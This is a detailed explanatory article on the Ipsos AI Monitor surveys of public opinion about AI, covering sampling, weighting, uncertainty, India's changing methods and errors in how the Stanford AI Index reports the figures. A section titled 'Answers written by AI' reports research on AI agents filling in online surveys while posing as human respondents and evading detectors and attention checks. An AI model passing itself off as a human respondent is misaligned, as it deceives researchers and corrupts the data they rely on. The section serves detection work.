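# How the Ipsos global surveys on AI are used, and what their methods can support

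## What the Ipsos AI surveys are and how they are run

The Ipsos AI Monitor is a survey of what people in about 30 countries think of artificial intelligence (AI). Ipsos is a market research and polling company founded in France in 1975 that now works in some 90 markets. It has run the survey five times, with the earliest interviews in late 2021 and the latest results in 2026. In each round, or wave, Ipsos asks around 20,000 people, most of them online, whether they agree with a set of statements about AI, and publishes the percentage in each country who do. It runs the survey on Global Advisor, its platform for multi-country online surveys.

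### The waves

The World Economic Forum commissioned the first wave of the AI Monitor from Ipsos, which announced the results in January 2022 in a press release, *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development* (2022). Ipsos reported the second wave in *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023). The name "AI Monitor" came later and is on the cover of Ipsos (2024). That report's introduction calls the 2023 survey the "second instalment" of the AI Monitor, so the survey for the Forum was the first. The other two reports in the series are Ipsos (2025) and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026).

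| Wave | Fieldwork | Countries | Respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 19 November–3 December 2021 | 28 | 19,504 |
| 2023 | 26 May–9 June 2023 | 31 | 22,816 |
| 2024 | 19 April–3 May 2024 | 32 | 23,685 |
| 2025 | 21 March–4 April 2025 | 30 | 23,216 |
| 2026 | published in 2026 | 32 | 23,532 |

Each wave is dated by its year of publication. This matters most for the 2022 wave, which measured opinion in late 2021. Its interviews ended almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ipsos calls the survey annual, but the first two waves were 18 months apart, and the later ones are a little under a year apart.

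The list of countries also changes from year to year. In 2023 Ipsos dropped China, Russia and Saudi Arabia and added Indonesia, Ireland, New Zealand, Romania, Singapore and Thailand. In 2024 it brought back China, added Switzerland and dropped Romania. In 2025 it included neither China nor New Zealand.

Ipsos's release on the first wave gives two totals for the number of respondents, 19,504 in the body and 19,054 in the method note at the end. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) also gives the second number. The sample plan was about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries and 500 in each of 17, which makes 19,500, so 19,504 is almost certainly right and the note has two digits swapped.

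Ipsos also runs a yearly survey for Google that is easy to confuse with the AI Monitor. It emphasizes who uses AI tools and for what, and it covered 17 countries in 2024 and 21 in both 2025 and 2026 (Ipsos, 2026). Its results do not belong in the same series as the AI Monitor's.

### Nicolas Boyon and Matt Carmichael

Ipsos's press release for the 2022 wave lists Nicolas Boyon, then Senior Vice President, Public Affairs, in the United States, and a media relations specialist as contacts. The release has no byline and does not describe Boyon as the survey's designer or director.

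Two Ipsos releases on the same 31-country survey in 2023 list different contacts. The global release of 10 July lists Matt Carmichael, then Senior Vice President, Marketing & Communications. Ipsos' *Australians most nervous globally about AI* (2023), released a day later, lists Boyon.

There is no such overlap from 2024 on. Carmichael signs the 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports, so crediting Boyon with them would be a mistake. The documents identify Boyon only as the contact for the 2022 wave and for at least one national release in 2023. It is safest to cite Ipsos as the author.

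### How Ipsos makes a country result

Nearly everywhere, Ipsos finds its respondents in an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. The alternative is a probability sample, in which the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a register of addresses. If a country has 30 million addresses and the pollster draws 3,000, each address has a one in 10,000 chance of being selected. Because the pollster knows that chance, it can calculate how far random selection is likely to move the result from the true figure. Nobody knows these chances for an opt-in panel. People who never joined have no chance of taking part, and people who like filling in questionnaires may differ from their neighbours in ways that affect their answers.

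**Sample size and age.** Ipsos interviews about 500 or about 1,000 people in most countries. In 2025, for example, it interviewed about 1,000 each in France, Brazil and the United States, about 500 each in Sweden, Mexico and South Korea, and about 2,000 in Japan. Almost every country's sample excludes people aged 75 and over. The minimum age is 16 in most countries, but 18 in the United States and Canada, 20 in Thailand, and 21 in Indonesia and Singapore.

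Ipsos runs the survey differently in India. For the 2022 wave it interviewed about 500 Indians online. Since 2023 it has used a separate survey, IndiaBus, and in each of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 waves it interviewed about 1,800 people face to face and 400 online. The Indian sample has no upper age limit. In the notes under the 2024 and 2025 charts, Ipsos still describes all respondents as "online adults", which is not true of most of the Indian respondents.

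Respondents see a list of statements and say how much they agree or disagree with each. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the chart report for the first wave, gives the full wording of the question. In that wave, Ipsos began the question by defining AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence". The 2024 and 2025 charts show the question without the definition.

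Ipsos then combines those who agree strongly with those who agree somewhat. The headline percentage doesn't show how many people gave each answer, though Ipsos sometimes reports this separately. In 2025, for example, 79% agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, and 40% agreed strongly, which leaves 39% who agreed somewhat.

Nor does everyone else disagree. On the statement about nervousness in 2024, the global figures were 50% agreeing and 41% disagreeing, with 9% in neither group. In Japan 25% agreed, 54% disagreed and 21% did neither. (The agree/disagree format has a further drawback, since some people tend to agree with whatever statement they see.)

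Ipsos then weights the answers, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches census figures. Suppose half of a country's adults are under 45, but 600 of 1,000 respondents are. Each younger respondent then counts as 0.83 of a person (500/600) and each older one as 1.25 (500/400). If 60% of the younger group and 40% of the older group agree with a statement, the raw result is 52% and the weighted result is 50%.

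Ipsos says in its method notes that it weights to the "demographic profile" of the adult population in the latest census, but it does not list the characteristics it uses. Weighting can correct an imbalance in characteristics the census counts, such as age or sex. It helps much less where panel members differ from other people of the same age and sex, and Ipsos describes its samples in many emerging markets as more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

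**Uncertainty.** Ipsos attaches a credibility interval to the finished percentage, a range of uncertainty it uses for online polls instead of the usual margin of error. The interval is plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500, slightly wider than the margins of about 3.1 and 4.4 points for a simple random sample. Intervals this wide make most country rankings unreliable. In 2024, Ireland ranked highest for nervousness at 67%, ahead of New Zealand at 66% and the United States, Great Britain and Australia at 64%. Ireland had only about 500 respondents, so that order could easily be due to chance.

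The 2025 figure for nervousness in the United States is 64%. This means that 64% of about 1,000 online panel members aged 18 to 74 agreed strongly or somewhat that products and services using AI make them nervous. The figure is weighted and has an uncertainty of plus or minus 3.5 points.

### From country results to a global average

The number that travels furthest is the one Ipsos calls the "global country average". It is the simple mean of the country results:

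global country average = (sum of the country percentages) / (number of countries)

In the 2022 wave, the 28 national figures for nervousness range from 20% in Japan to 53% in India. They add up to 1,099, so their simple average is 39.25%, which Ipsos reports as 39%.

Every country counts equally in the average, whatever its population or number of interviews. Singapore, with about six million people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and Japan's 2,000 respondents in 2025 together had the same weight as Hungary's 500. Ipsos says in each method note from 2022 to 2025 that it has not adjusted the average for population and that the figure is "not intended to suggest a total result". An average of 50% can therefore be described as "on average across 32 countries, 50% agree", but not as "half the world's people agree".

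### The statements that come back

Most of the figures that people quote come from five statements. One is about the respondent's own understanding of AI. The other four begin with "Products and services using artificial intelligence", which the table leaves out.

| Statement | First asked | Average in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I have a good understanding of what artificial intelligence is" | 2022 | 72% |
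| "... make me excited" | 2023 | 51% |
| "... make me nervous" | 2022 | 50% |
| "... have more benefits than drawbacks" | 2022 | 55% |
| "... will profoundly change my daily life in the next 3-5 years" | 2022 | 66% |

The 72% measures people's confidence in their own knowledge, since Ipsos does not test what they know. In 2025, 67% said they had a good understanding of AI, but only 52% said they knew which products and services use it.

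Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness in separate statements, and a respondent can agree with both, so the 51% and 50% include some of the same people. In Thailand in 2025, 79% said that AI products excited them and 58% said that AI products made them nervous. These figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of the Thai sample must have agreed with both statements. Ipsos reports that across the 2026 wave as a whole, the excited and the nervous are in many cases the same people.

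The questions around this core change. In 2022 Ipsos asked whether people trusted companies that use AI as much as other companies. By 2023 it was asking more narrowly whether people trusted such companies to protect personal data, and whether they trusted AI not to discriminate between groups. Ipsos added a matching statement about trusting *people* not to discriminate in 2024, and one about government regulation in 2025. The 2026 topics include time saved at work, AI's environmental impact and chatbot answers that advertisers have influenced.

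Some questions that look similar across waves are not comparable. In 2022, Ipsos asked whether AI would make 13 areas of life, including employment, better or worse "for you and your family". In 2024 and 2025, respondents could also answer "stay the same", and Ipsos asked separately about "my job" and "the job market". The 47% who said in 2022 that they expected employment to improve and the 31% who said in 2025 that they expected a better job market therefore cannot be plotted as a single trend. The "my job" question also has a narrower base, because Ipsos puts it only to people who have a job.

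The full report is also a better source for numbers where it is available, because Ipsos' summaries sometimes differ from it by a point or round generously. The 2025 report puts the share who say AI has already changed their lives at 52%, while Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) has 53%. The web page for the 2026 wave rounds the 62% of workers who say that AI has saved them time to "two-thirds".

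### Who reuses the figures

The best-known user of the surveys is Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* compares the 2022 and 2023 waves in its chapter on public opinion, and the *AI Index Report 2026* charts four waves, from 2022 to 2025. Journalists take figures both from Ipsos directly and from the AI Index.

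People use the Ipsos reports for practical reasons. They are free to download, a new one comes out most years, and each has results for about 30 countries from a shared questionnaire. Collecting the same data independently would mean paying for more than 20,000 interviews in dozens of languages. Ipsos has a commercial reason to give the results away, since it sells research to companies, and much of the 2025 report is about what the findings mean for brands. That probably also explains why so many of the survey statements are about products and services and so few are about the risks of AI to society.

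Ipsos also makes it easy to compare results over time. For repeated statements, the 2025 report shows each country's new figure beside those for 2023 and 2024, so an outside author can build a trend chart in a few minutes.

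## Checking whom a country's sample stands for

Anyone who wants to use a country's figure should start with the methodology page at the end of each AI Monitor report. After giving the dates, age limits and number of interviews, Ipsos sorts most of the countries into two lists. It considers the samples on the first list representative of the country's adults under 75. It describes the samples on the second as more urban, more educated and/or more affluent than the population, and says their results reflect the more "connected" segment. In the 2026 report, the first list has 17 countries and the second has 15, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, South Africa and Thailand.

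A country's wealth doesn't reliably indicate whether Ipsos classes its sample as representative or connected. In 2025, Ipsos classed Argentina's sample as representative and those of Ireland and Singapore as connected.

The lists matter for interpreting the best-known pattern in these surveys, that people in emerging countries are more enthusiastic about AI. In 2025, a majority said that AI products excited them in 13 of the 30 countries. All of these except South Korea had a connected sample or, in India's case, an urban one. Ireland was the only country with a connected sample where fewer than half were excited. So the enthusiastic and sceptical countries also differ in the kind of sample Ipsos has there. Sampling is unlikely to explain all of a gap as large as the one between Indonesia (80%) and Canada (31%), but the AI Monitor cannot show how much it explains.

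### Why weighting does not repair this

Weighting can rebalance the people in a sample, but it can't supply those who are absent from it altogether. In an online survey, that means nearly everyone who is offline. The true figure for a country is a mixture:

true share = c × (share among people the survey can reach) + (1 − c) × (share among everyone else)

Here c is the proportion of adults the survey can reach. Suppose c is 60%, and 80% of the adults within reach agree with a statement. The figure for all adults is then 68% if half of the others would agree, and 56% if only a fifth would. Weighting can improve the estimate of 80%, but there are no interviews with the others to weight.

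Panel members also differ from other internet users in ways that a census does not record. Legleye, Chauvet and colleagues studied this in *Who are the online panelists* (2025), using a French government survey whose sample the national statistics institute had drawn at random from an official register. Of the 14,892 respondents, 712 were or had been members of an online panel. The researchers weighted these 712 to match the full sample on age, sex, education, standard of living and several other characteristics. Even after this weighting, 21% of the panel members had expressed political views online, against 12% of internet users in general, and 70% had looked up health information, against 55%. The study covers one country and has no questions about AI, but people who are this active online may well be more interested in AI too.

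Ipsos makes a similar point when promoting a different product, its US probability panel. *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025), an Ipsos memo about the panel, cites research showing that opt-in respondents are more likely than other people to agree with statements such as "I usually try new products before other people do". Someone who likes to try new products first is probably also more likely than average to call AI products exciting. The memo also cites, with approval, the conclusion that demographic weighting cannot remove the biases of opt-in samples.

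Ipsos published its 2022 results by education and household income, averaged across the 28 countries. These averages give an idea of the direction of the bias.

| % who agree, 2022 wave | Low education | Medium education | High education | Low income | High income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good understanding of AI | 56 | 64 | 71 | 57 | 71 |
| AI products make my life easier | 53 | 58 | 67 | 56 | 66 |
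| More benefits than drawbacks | 45 | 50 | 59 | 50 | 57 |
| AI products make me nervous | 41 | 37 | 40 | 41 | 38 |

In a hypothetical country, 20% of adults have a high level of education, 40% a medium one and 40% a low one, but in the survey sample the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. If each education group answered as in the table, 55% of the sample would see more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 50% of the country. The share reporting a "good understanding" would be 67% in the sample and 62% in the country, and the share who are nervous would be 39% in both.

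Weighting by education would correct this error, if Ipsos does it. The table is more useful as a hint about the offline people missing from the sample. If they resemble the less educated people who are online, an online sample overstates how well a population thinks it understands AI and how much it likes AI, but its estimate of nervousness is roughly correct.

### India, where the method changed twice

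Ipsos interviewed people in India online in 2022, mostly face-to-face in the next three waves, and online again in 2026, this time with about 1,000 people.

| Wave | Method in India | Good understanding | More benefits than drawbacks | Excited | Nervous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Online | 72% | 71% | not asked | 53% |
| 2023 | Mostly face to face | 64% | 65% | 66% | 58% |
| 2024 | Mostly face to face | 64% | 62% | 63% | 51% |
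| 2025 | Mostly face to face | 67% | 67% | 65% | 65% |
| 2026 | Online | 82% | 80% | 79% | 63% |

India's sample, interviewed mostly face to face, was far from representative of the country, where most people live in rural areas. In 2025 Ipsos described it as a large subset of the urban population, limited to socio-economic classes A, B and C in cities and larger towns. Interviewers could, however, reach city dwellers who would never join an online panel.

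After Ipsos introduced face-to-face interviews, the share of respondents reporting a "good understanding" of AI fell by 8 points and the share seeing "more benefits than drawbacks" fell by 6, although the global averages for both rose slightly. After Ipsos dropped the interviews, reported understanding rose by 15 points, perceived benefits by 13 and excitement by 14, while the global averages for benefits and excitement each fell by a point. Random variation between samples of these sizes would explain a difference of only about 4 points.

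This looks like the effect of a different sample. Agreement jumped on the statements about understanding and benefits, where people with more and less education differ a lot. It moved by only 2 points on nervousness, where they hardly differ. The results Ipsos published in 2024 contain another hint, as 17 or 18% of Indian respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with each of the four statements, about twice the global average for three of them. The interviewers may have been reaching people with no settled view of AI. Ipsos's 2026 report doesn't show earlier Indian figures beside the new ones, presumably because Ipsos doesn't consider them comparable.

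Indian opinion may still have changed. Nervousness about AI in India rose from 51% to 65% between 2024 and 2025 with no change of method, so a swing of this size can happen within a year. If India resembles the other countries, the 2026 jump is also too big for education alone to explain. In the 2022 wave, the highest and lowest education groups differed by 15 points on understanding and 14 on benefits, so the Indian sample would have had to go from almost entirely low to almost entirely high education. The gap may be wider in India, people may answer differently when an interviewer is present, or more Indians may have come to like AI.

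Ipsos could help clarify the cause of the jump by publishing the answers of the 400 or so Indians it interviewed online in 2025. If about 80% of them already saw more benefits than drawbacks, the jump is mostly an effect of method. Until then, it is safest to treat the 2026 figure as the view of Indians on an online panel. The Indian trade site Adgully used the label "urban Indians" in its article on the 2022 wave, *AI has more benefits than drawbacks believe 71% urban Indians*. That label is better than "Indians" but still too broad for an online sample.

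### What the credibility interval leaves out

Ipsos's credibility interval, plus or minus 3.5 points for 1,000 people and 5 points for 500, includes none of this. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin when opinion is evenly split is 0.98/√n. This formula gives 3.5 points for about 780 people and 5 points for about 380, so Ipsos in effect treats its samples of 1,000 and 500 as equivalent to random samples of those smaller sizes.

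The term "credibility interval" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a range that probably contains the true value, given the data and some assumptions. The assumption that matters here is that the weighted panel members resemble a random draw from the population. If they don't, the interval is in the wrong place, and interviewing more people makes it narrower without moving it closer to the truth.

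The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, considers a margin of sampling error misleading for an opt-in sample and advises pollsters not to claim "representativeness" for such samples (quoted in Langer, 2026, *Opt-in Online Research*). Ipsos avoids the term "margin of error", but it lists some countries' samples as representative, which is hard to reconcile with AAPOR's advice against such claims.

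Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* is the best evidence on the size of the errors that a credibility interval leaves out. In June and July 2021 Pew, a US research organisation, gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 US adults each, three from probability panels and three from opt-in sources. It weighted all six in the same way and compared the results with 28 benchmarks from high-quality government data, on subjects such as health, work and voting. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average, and the probability panels by 2.6. The margin of error for a simple random sample of 5,000 is only about 1.4 points, so most of the opt-in error was of the kind that a credibility interval leaves out.

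The opt-in samples were especially inaccurate for young adults. On the 25 benchmarks with figures for subgroups, the average error for people aged 18 to 29 was 11.2 points in the opt-in samples and 3.6 in the probability panels. This is a reason for caution with the AI Monitor's results for Gen Z. Other pollsters face this issue too. *Reflections from AAPOR 2026* (2026), by the Swedish polling company Novus, mentions that YouGov fully retracted a finding about Gen Z churchgoers.

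Pew traced much of the error to "bogus respondents", who make little or no effort to answer truthfully and usually say yes. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1 to 2% in the probability panels. In a survey made up largely of statements to agree with, such people would push up almost every headline figure, including those for both excitement and nervousness. If 8% of a sample agree with everything and half of the rest agree with a given statement, the result is 54% rather than 50%.

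The Pew results don't provide a way to correct Ipsos's results. Pew kept the vendors anonymous and worked only in the United States. It also tested mostly facts about people's lives, because there are no official statistics on what people think of AI.

### Answers written by AI

Pew's interviews predate ChatGPT. Respondents can now ask a large language model (LLM) for answers or have an AI agent complete the whole survey. SSRS, a polling company that runs a probability panel, explains in *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help* that opt-in samples are especially exposed because anyone can join, so an operator can program bots to create many accounts and take hundreds of surveys a day. Researchers have begun to call the problem "LLM pollution", as in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025). A more recent worry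 is the one in the title of *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026).

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had several LLMs answer three real surveys and tested whether existing detectors could tell the resulting answers from human ones. The detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than guessing when an agent imitated an entire respondent. The agents still left traces in their behaviour, and a method that combined these traces raised the average detection score by 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

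Other safeguards also look weaker than they did. Many pollsters use attention checks, such as a question that tells the respondent to pick a particular answer. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) raises the concern that these checks may no longer separate people from machines, although different models still fail on different parts of them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers recorded keystrokes, mouse activity and timing in a realistic survey, and found that explicitly telling respondents not to use AI had relatively little effect. More reassuringly, they found that AI agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people.

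Much of this research is about detecting AI in written answers, but the core questions of the AI Monitor have only boxes to tick, so there is no text for a detector to analyze. None of these studies measures how many of Ipsos's respondents use AI to answer, and Ipsos's 2025 method note does not mention any check for it. We also don't know in which direction such use would skew the results. Comparisons with the 2022 wave are the most vulnerable to this error because it is the only wave from before ChatGPT.

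### The case for opt-in panels

Opt-in panels are popular for good reasons. Legleye and colleagues, who firmly oppose using them alone for accurate population figures, acknowledge that they are fast and cost less than even an online survey of a random sample. Surveying a random sample in 30 countries every year would be a much bigger undertaking, and Ipsos might not publish the results for free. Panel members also answer in private, so they have less reason to say what an interviewer might like to hear.

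Ipsos also uses much the same method in nearly every country, which removes one source of false differences between them. An opt-in panel can also show trends even if its estimate for any single year is wrong. If a panel overstates excitement by 6 points every year, the error doesn't affect the measured change between years. But the trend is distorted if the bias changes, which could happen if panelists are recruited differently or more answers are written by AI.

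Probability samples can also be inaccurate. Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the question, cites an analysis by Enns and Rothschild of 355 polls from the two months before the 2020 US election. The 81 polls with probability samples all overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote, and their average error of 6 points was larger than that of the other polls. In Pew's test, the probability panels overstated turnout by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples were within 3 points. Pew attributes this to the probability panels having too many politically engaged people. Random selection does not help much with a question like turnout if the people who agree to take part differ from those who refuse.

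### KnowledgePanel

In the United States, Ipsos has its own probability panel, KnowledgePanel, which people cannot sign up for themselves. Ipsos draws addresses at random from the Postal Service's list, invites the households by mail, and provides a tablet and a data plan to those without internet access. Coopersmith, Tyson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel*, report that the panel has about 60,000 members and that its samples differed from official benchmarks by 2.1 to 2.4 points on average in their 2025 tests. The researchers work for Ipsos and used different benchmarks from Pew, but their result is close to the 2.6 points Pew found for probability panels.

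The research group Epoch AI uses KnowledgePanel to survey how Americans use AI. It polled 2,021 adults in March 2026. The October wave, in its *Polling on AI usage* (2026), has 2,015 respondents and is the first of a monthly series. That survey's list of AI services included a fictitious one, and before delivering the data, Ipsos removed anyone who claimed to use it.

Epoch AI also publishes the data and bases its uncertainty ranges on the weights it actually used. It calculates an effective sample size:

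effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the earlier example of 600 younger and 400 older respondents, with weights of 0.83 and 1.25, the effective sample size is 960. Weighting therefore reduces the survey's precision by about as much as losing 40 interviews would. Readers of the AI Monitor cannot do this calculation because the published reports do not include the weights.

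Epoch AI's polls are therefore a better source than an opt-in survey for the share of Americans who use AI. They can't be used to compare countries, and panels of this kind take time and money to build. Ipsos launched a French KnowledgePanel, with 15,000 members, only in 2024.

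## Checking a global average or a trend in the AI Index and the press

People often come across Ipsos figures in Stanford's AI Index or in news stories about it. A reader can check a figure with a few minutes of arithmetic, using the country results in the Ipsos report for the same year.

### How the AI Index uses the AI Monitor

*Public Opinion* (Capstick, 2025), a chapter in the 2025 edition of the Index, draws almost all of its international material from the AI Monitor's 2022, 2023 and 2024 waves. Its first highlight is that the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024. The chapter also reports that the share rose in 18 of the 26 countries surveyed in both years. That count is better evidence of a change than the two averages, because the averages cover different sets of countries, 28 in 2022 and 32 in 2024.

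The 2026 chapter, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), has a wider range of sources, including Pew and a workplace survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, but its first three highlights still come from the AI Monitor. It also includes 2025 results for China, which are not in Ipsos's published report for that year. According to a footnote, Ipsos supplied them. An average in the Index can therefore differ from Ipsos's by a point or so without either being wrong. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Matt Carmichael of Ipsos as a contributor to the chapter.

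### The rise from 55% to 59%

The first highlight in the 2026 chapter is that the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Ipsos gives 56% for 2025, which matches the average of the 30 country results in its report (1,679 ÷ 30 ≈ 56.0).

The Chinese data cannot account for the difference. If every single respondent in China had agreed, the average would have been:

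(1,679 + 100) / 31 = 57.4%

With China's 2024 figure of 83%, the average is 56.8%. China's figure would have to be about 135% for the average to round to 59%.

The same chart has a larger discrepancy that the text does not mention. It shows 55% of respondents trusting other people not to discriminate, up from 45% in 2024. Ipsos reports 45% for 2025 as well, and adding China would raise that to only 47% even if every respondent there agreed. For the other nine statements in the chart, the Index is within one percentage point of Ipsos, a difference that an extra country could explain.

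The country figures look sound too. Stanford HAI reports that the share seeing more benefits rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. Adding these increases to the 2022 figures in Capstick's chapter gives 49%, 41% and 43%, which match the Ipsos report.

Stanford HAI does not explain the 59%, and the web version of its *Public Opinion* (2026) still had it on 25 November 2026, with no correction. Other parts of that page have evidently been revised. For example, the PDF's highlights give the share of US work hours that experts expect AI to assist by 2030 as 80%, while the web page has 18%, which matches the body of the chapter. Until Stanford HAI corrects or explains its number, 56% is the one to cite. The choice matters because optimism rose by one point on Ipsos's averages and by four on the Index's.

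The number changed again in Stanford HAI's own summary of the report. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, writes that 59% of people reported feeling optimistic about AI's benefits, "up from 52%", and that nervousness showed "a 2% increase to 52%". The first comparison starts in 2022 and the second in 2024, but Lynch gives neither year. Readers will probably conclude that optimism is growing much faster than nervousness. Measured from 2022 in both cases, the Index's own figures show optimism up 7 points and nervousness up 13. (An increase from 50% to 52% is also 2 percentage points, not 2%.)

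### Nervousness, jobs and the survey for Google

The 2026 chapter gives two figures for the rise in nervousness between 2024 and 2025. One passage gives a rise of 2 points, to 52%, and a later one gives a rise of 3 points, with excitement down by 1. The later figures match Ipsos's published averages, which went from 50% to 53% for nervousness and from 53% to 52% for excitement. The 52% for nervousness is consistent with adding China, where nervousness was below 50%. Either figure is defensible, but a writer should not take the level from one passage and the change from the other.

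A more confusing mistake is that the chapter pairs its jobs figures with the wrong chart. Stanford HAI describes a question about whether AI will create more jobs than it eliminates, and reports that 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expect it to eliminate jobs. The accompanying chart instead shows whether people would rather advance science and medicine through AI or protect industries through regulation. The same chart appears later in the chapter beside the right text, with two more countries, Argentina and Ireland. The chapter therefore has no chart against which to check the jobs figures, although Lynch repeats the claim about Americans.

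The innovation chart comes from a survey that Ipsos conducted for Google and published in January 2026. The jobs figures probably come from it too, since the text mentions Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which was in the 2025 AI Monitor. In the Google survey, 58% on average favoured advancing science, medicine and other fields, and 41% favoured protecting industries. The two options leave out most reasons people want regulation, such as privacy or safety. Someone who wants strict rules on AI in medicine might reasonably choose either. Google also has a stake in the answer, so anyone citing the 58% should name the client and describe both options.

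Another result from the Google survey is easily mistaken for one from the AI Monitor. Across the Google survey's 21 countries, 52% said they were at least somewhat excited about using AI for companionship (10% extremely, 16% very and 26% somewhat). The AI Monitor's average for excitement in 2025 was also 52%, but it measured agreement with a statement about AI products and services in general, in a different set of countries.

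The Index is also inconsistent in its warnings about sampling. It warns that Melbourne/KPMG's online sample may contain too many young, urban and well-educated people in emerging economies, such as Nigeria. It includes no such warning beside the AI Monitor results, though Ipsos itself classes 12 of its 2025 samples as connected. These include the samples from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the countries that the second highlight presents as among the world's most optimistic.

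### Comparing the same countries

When the list of countries changes, the average can move even if nobody changes their mind. A like-for-like comparison removes this effect by averaging only the countries that Ipsos surveyed by the same method in both waves.

In the 28 countries that can be compared, the average for "more benefits than drawbacks" fell from 56.0% to 54.1% in 2026, and 17 of the 28 went down. The published average fell only from 56% to 55% because it now included two very positive results, China at 85% and India's new online sample at 80%. Adding these two to the 28 raises the 2026 average to 56.0%, and adding the two remaining countries lowers it to the published 55%.

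The table shows this comparison and three others. In the comparisons of 2024 with 2025, the same-country averages cover the 30 countries in the 2025 report.

| Statement | Waves | Published averages | Same countries only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More benefits than drawbacks | 2024 and 2025 | 55% → 56% | 54.4% → 56.0% (30 countries) |
| More benefits than drawbacks | 2025 and 2026 | 56% → 55% | 56.0% → 54.1% (28 countries) |
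| Nervous | 2022 and 2023 | 39% → 52% | 37–42% → 51% (25 countries) |
| Nervous | 2024 and 2025 | 50% → 53% | 50.5% → 52.5% (30 countries) |

Optimism rose by 1.6 points in 2025 and fell by about as much in 2026. A reader who compared only the Index's 59% with Ipsos's 55% for 2026 would see a drop of 4 points.

Nervousness rose between 2022 and 2023 even when the same countries are compared. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia left the survey after 2022. National figures that year ranged from 20% to 53%, so whatever those three countries' results were, the other 25 must have averaged between 37% and 42%. In 2023 the same 25 averaged 51%, a rise of at least 9 points. India's method changed between those waves, but its result rose by only 5 points, which adds 0.2 to the average. Ipsos's *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) says that attitudes moved suddenly when ChatGPT arrived and have not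 shifted much since, and the like-for-like figures support that.

For anyone repeating these calculations, the 2025 report is a better source for the 2025 values than the 2026 report, which also includes them, because text extracted from the 2026 PDF scrambles the columns for earlier years. The 2025 PDF has a similar problem, because the extracted text puts 2023 first for some charts and 2024 first for others. Switzerland joined the survey in 2024, so the column where it has "N/A" is 2023.

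### How large a change has to be

A change between two waves is less certain than either result, because both samples contain random error. If the two samples are independent, the uncertainty of the change is:

√(first interval² + second interval²)

Ipsos's intervals are 3.5 points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500, so the margin on the difference between two samples is about ±5 points when both have 1,000 people and ±7 when both have 500. The US result for "more benefits" rose from 39% in 2024 to 42% in 2025, and the result in Great Britain fell from 46% to 43%. Both changes are well within the margin.

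Averages are steadier than single-country figures because random errors in different countries partly cancel out. For the changes in the table that cover 28 or 30 countries, the uncertainty is a little over 1 point. The rise in optimism in 2025 and the fall in 2026 are both only slightly larger than that. The calculation covers only random error. If Ipsos's panels changed in the same direction in many countries at once, the resulting errors would not cancel out.

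Highlights about the country with the biggest change need particular care. Even if opinion had not moved anywhere between 2024 and 2025, the largest apparent rise on any one statement would typically be 6 or 7 points, given 30 countries and samples of these sizes. The Index highlights Malaysia as having the largest increase in people expecting AI to change their daily lives, up 9 points. In the Ipsos report, Malaysia's figures for 2023 to 2025 are 78%, 71% and 80%, so most of that increase made up for a fall the year before.

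India is a stronger case, but it has the same pattern. The Index's third highlight is that nervousness rose more in India than in any other country, by 14 points. That is far too large to be chance, since Ipsos interviewed about 2,200 Indians each year and the uncertainty of the change is only about 3 points. But nervousness had dipped from 58% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, so half of the rise only returned it to its earlier level. Over the two years it rose 7 points, to 65%. The small drop to 63% in 2026 means little because that figure comes from the new online sample. The 2-point rise in India's excitement, which the Index calls a "modest increase", could easily be chance.

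India's jump accounts for nearly a quarter of the total rise in nervousness across the 30 countries. Without India, the like-for-like increase in the average in 2025 would have been 1.6 points rather than 2.0.

### From respondents to "the world"

Writers often claim more for a figure than the survey can support. Capstick describes the rise from 52% to 55% as a change in the proportion of "the global population", and Lynch writes of "59% of people". Ipsos's own web page for the 2026 wave refers to "almost an even number of people" being excited and nervous, although the figures are averages of country results.

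A headline like "53% of the world is nervous about AI" would be wrong even for the countries in the survey. India has about 40% of the combined population of the 30 countries in the 2025 wave, but a thirtieth of the weight in the average. Weighting the countries by population would raise the average for nervousness from 53% to roughly 57%, and the average for "more benefits" from 56% to about 62%. The weighted averages are not good estimates of world opinion either, because they depend heavily on a sample of urban Indians and more than half of the world's people live outside the 30 countries.

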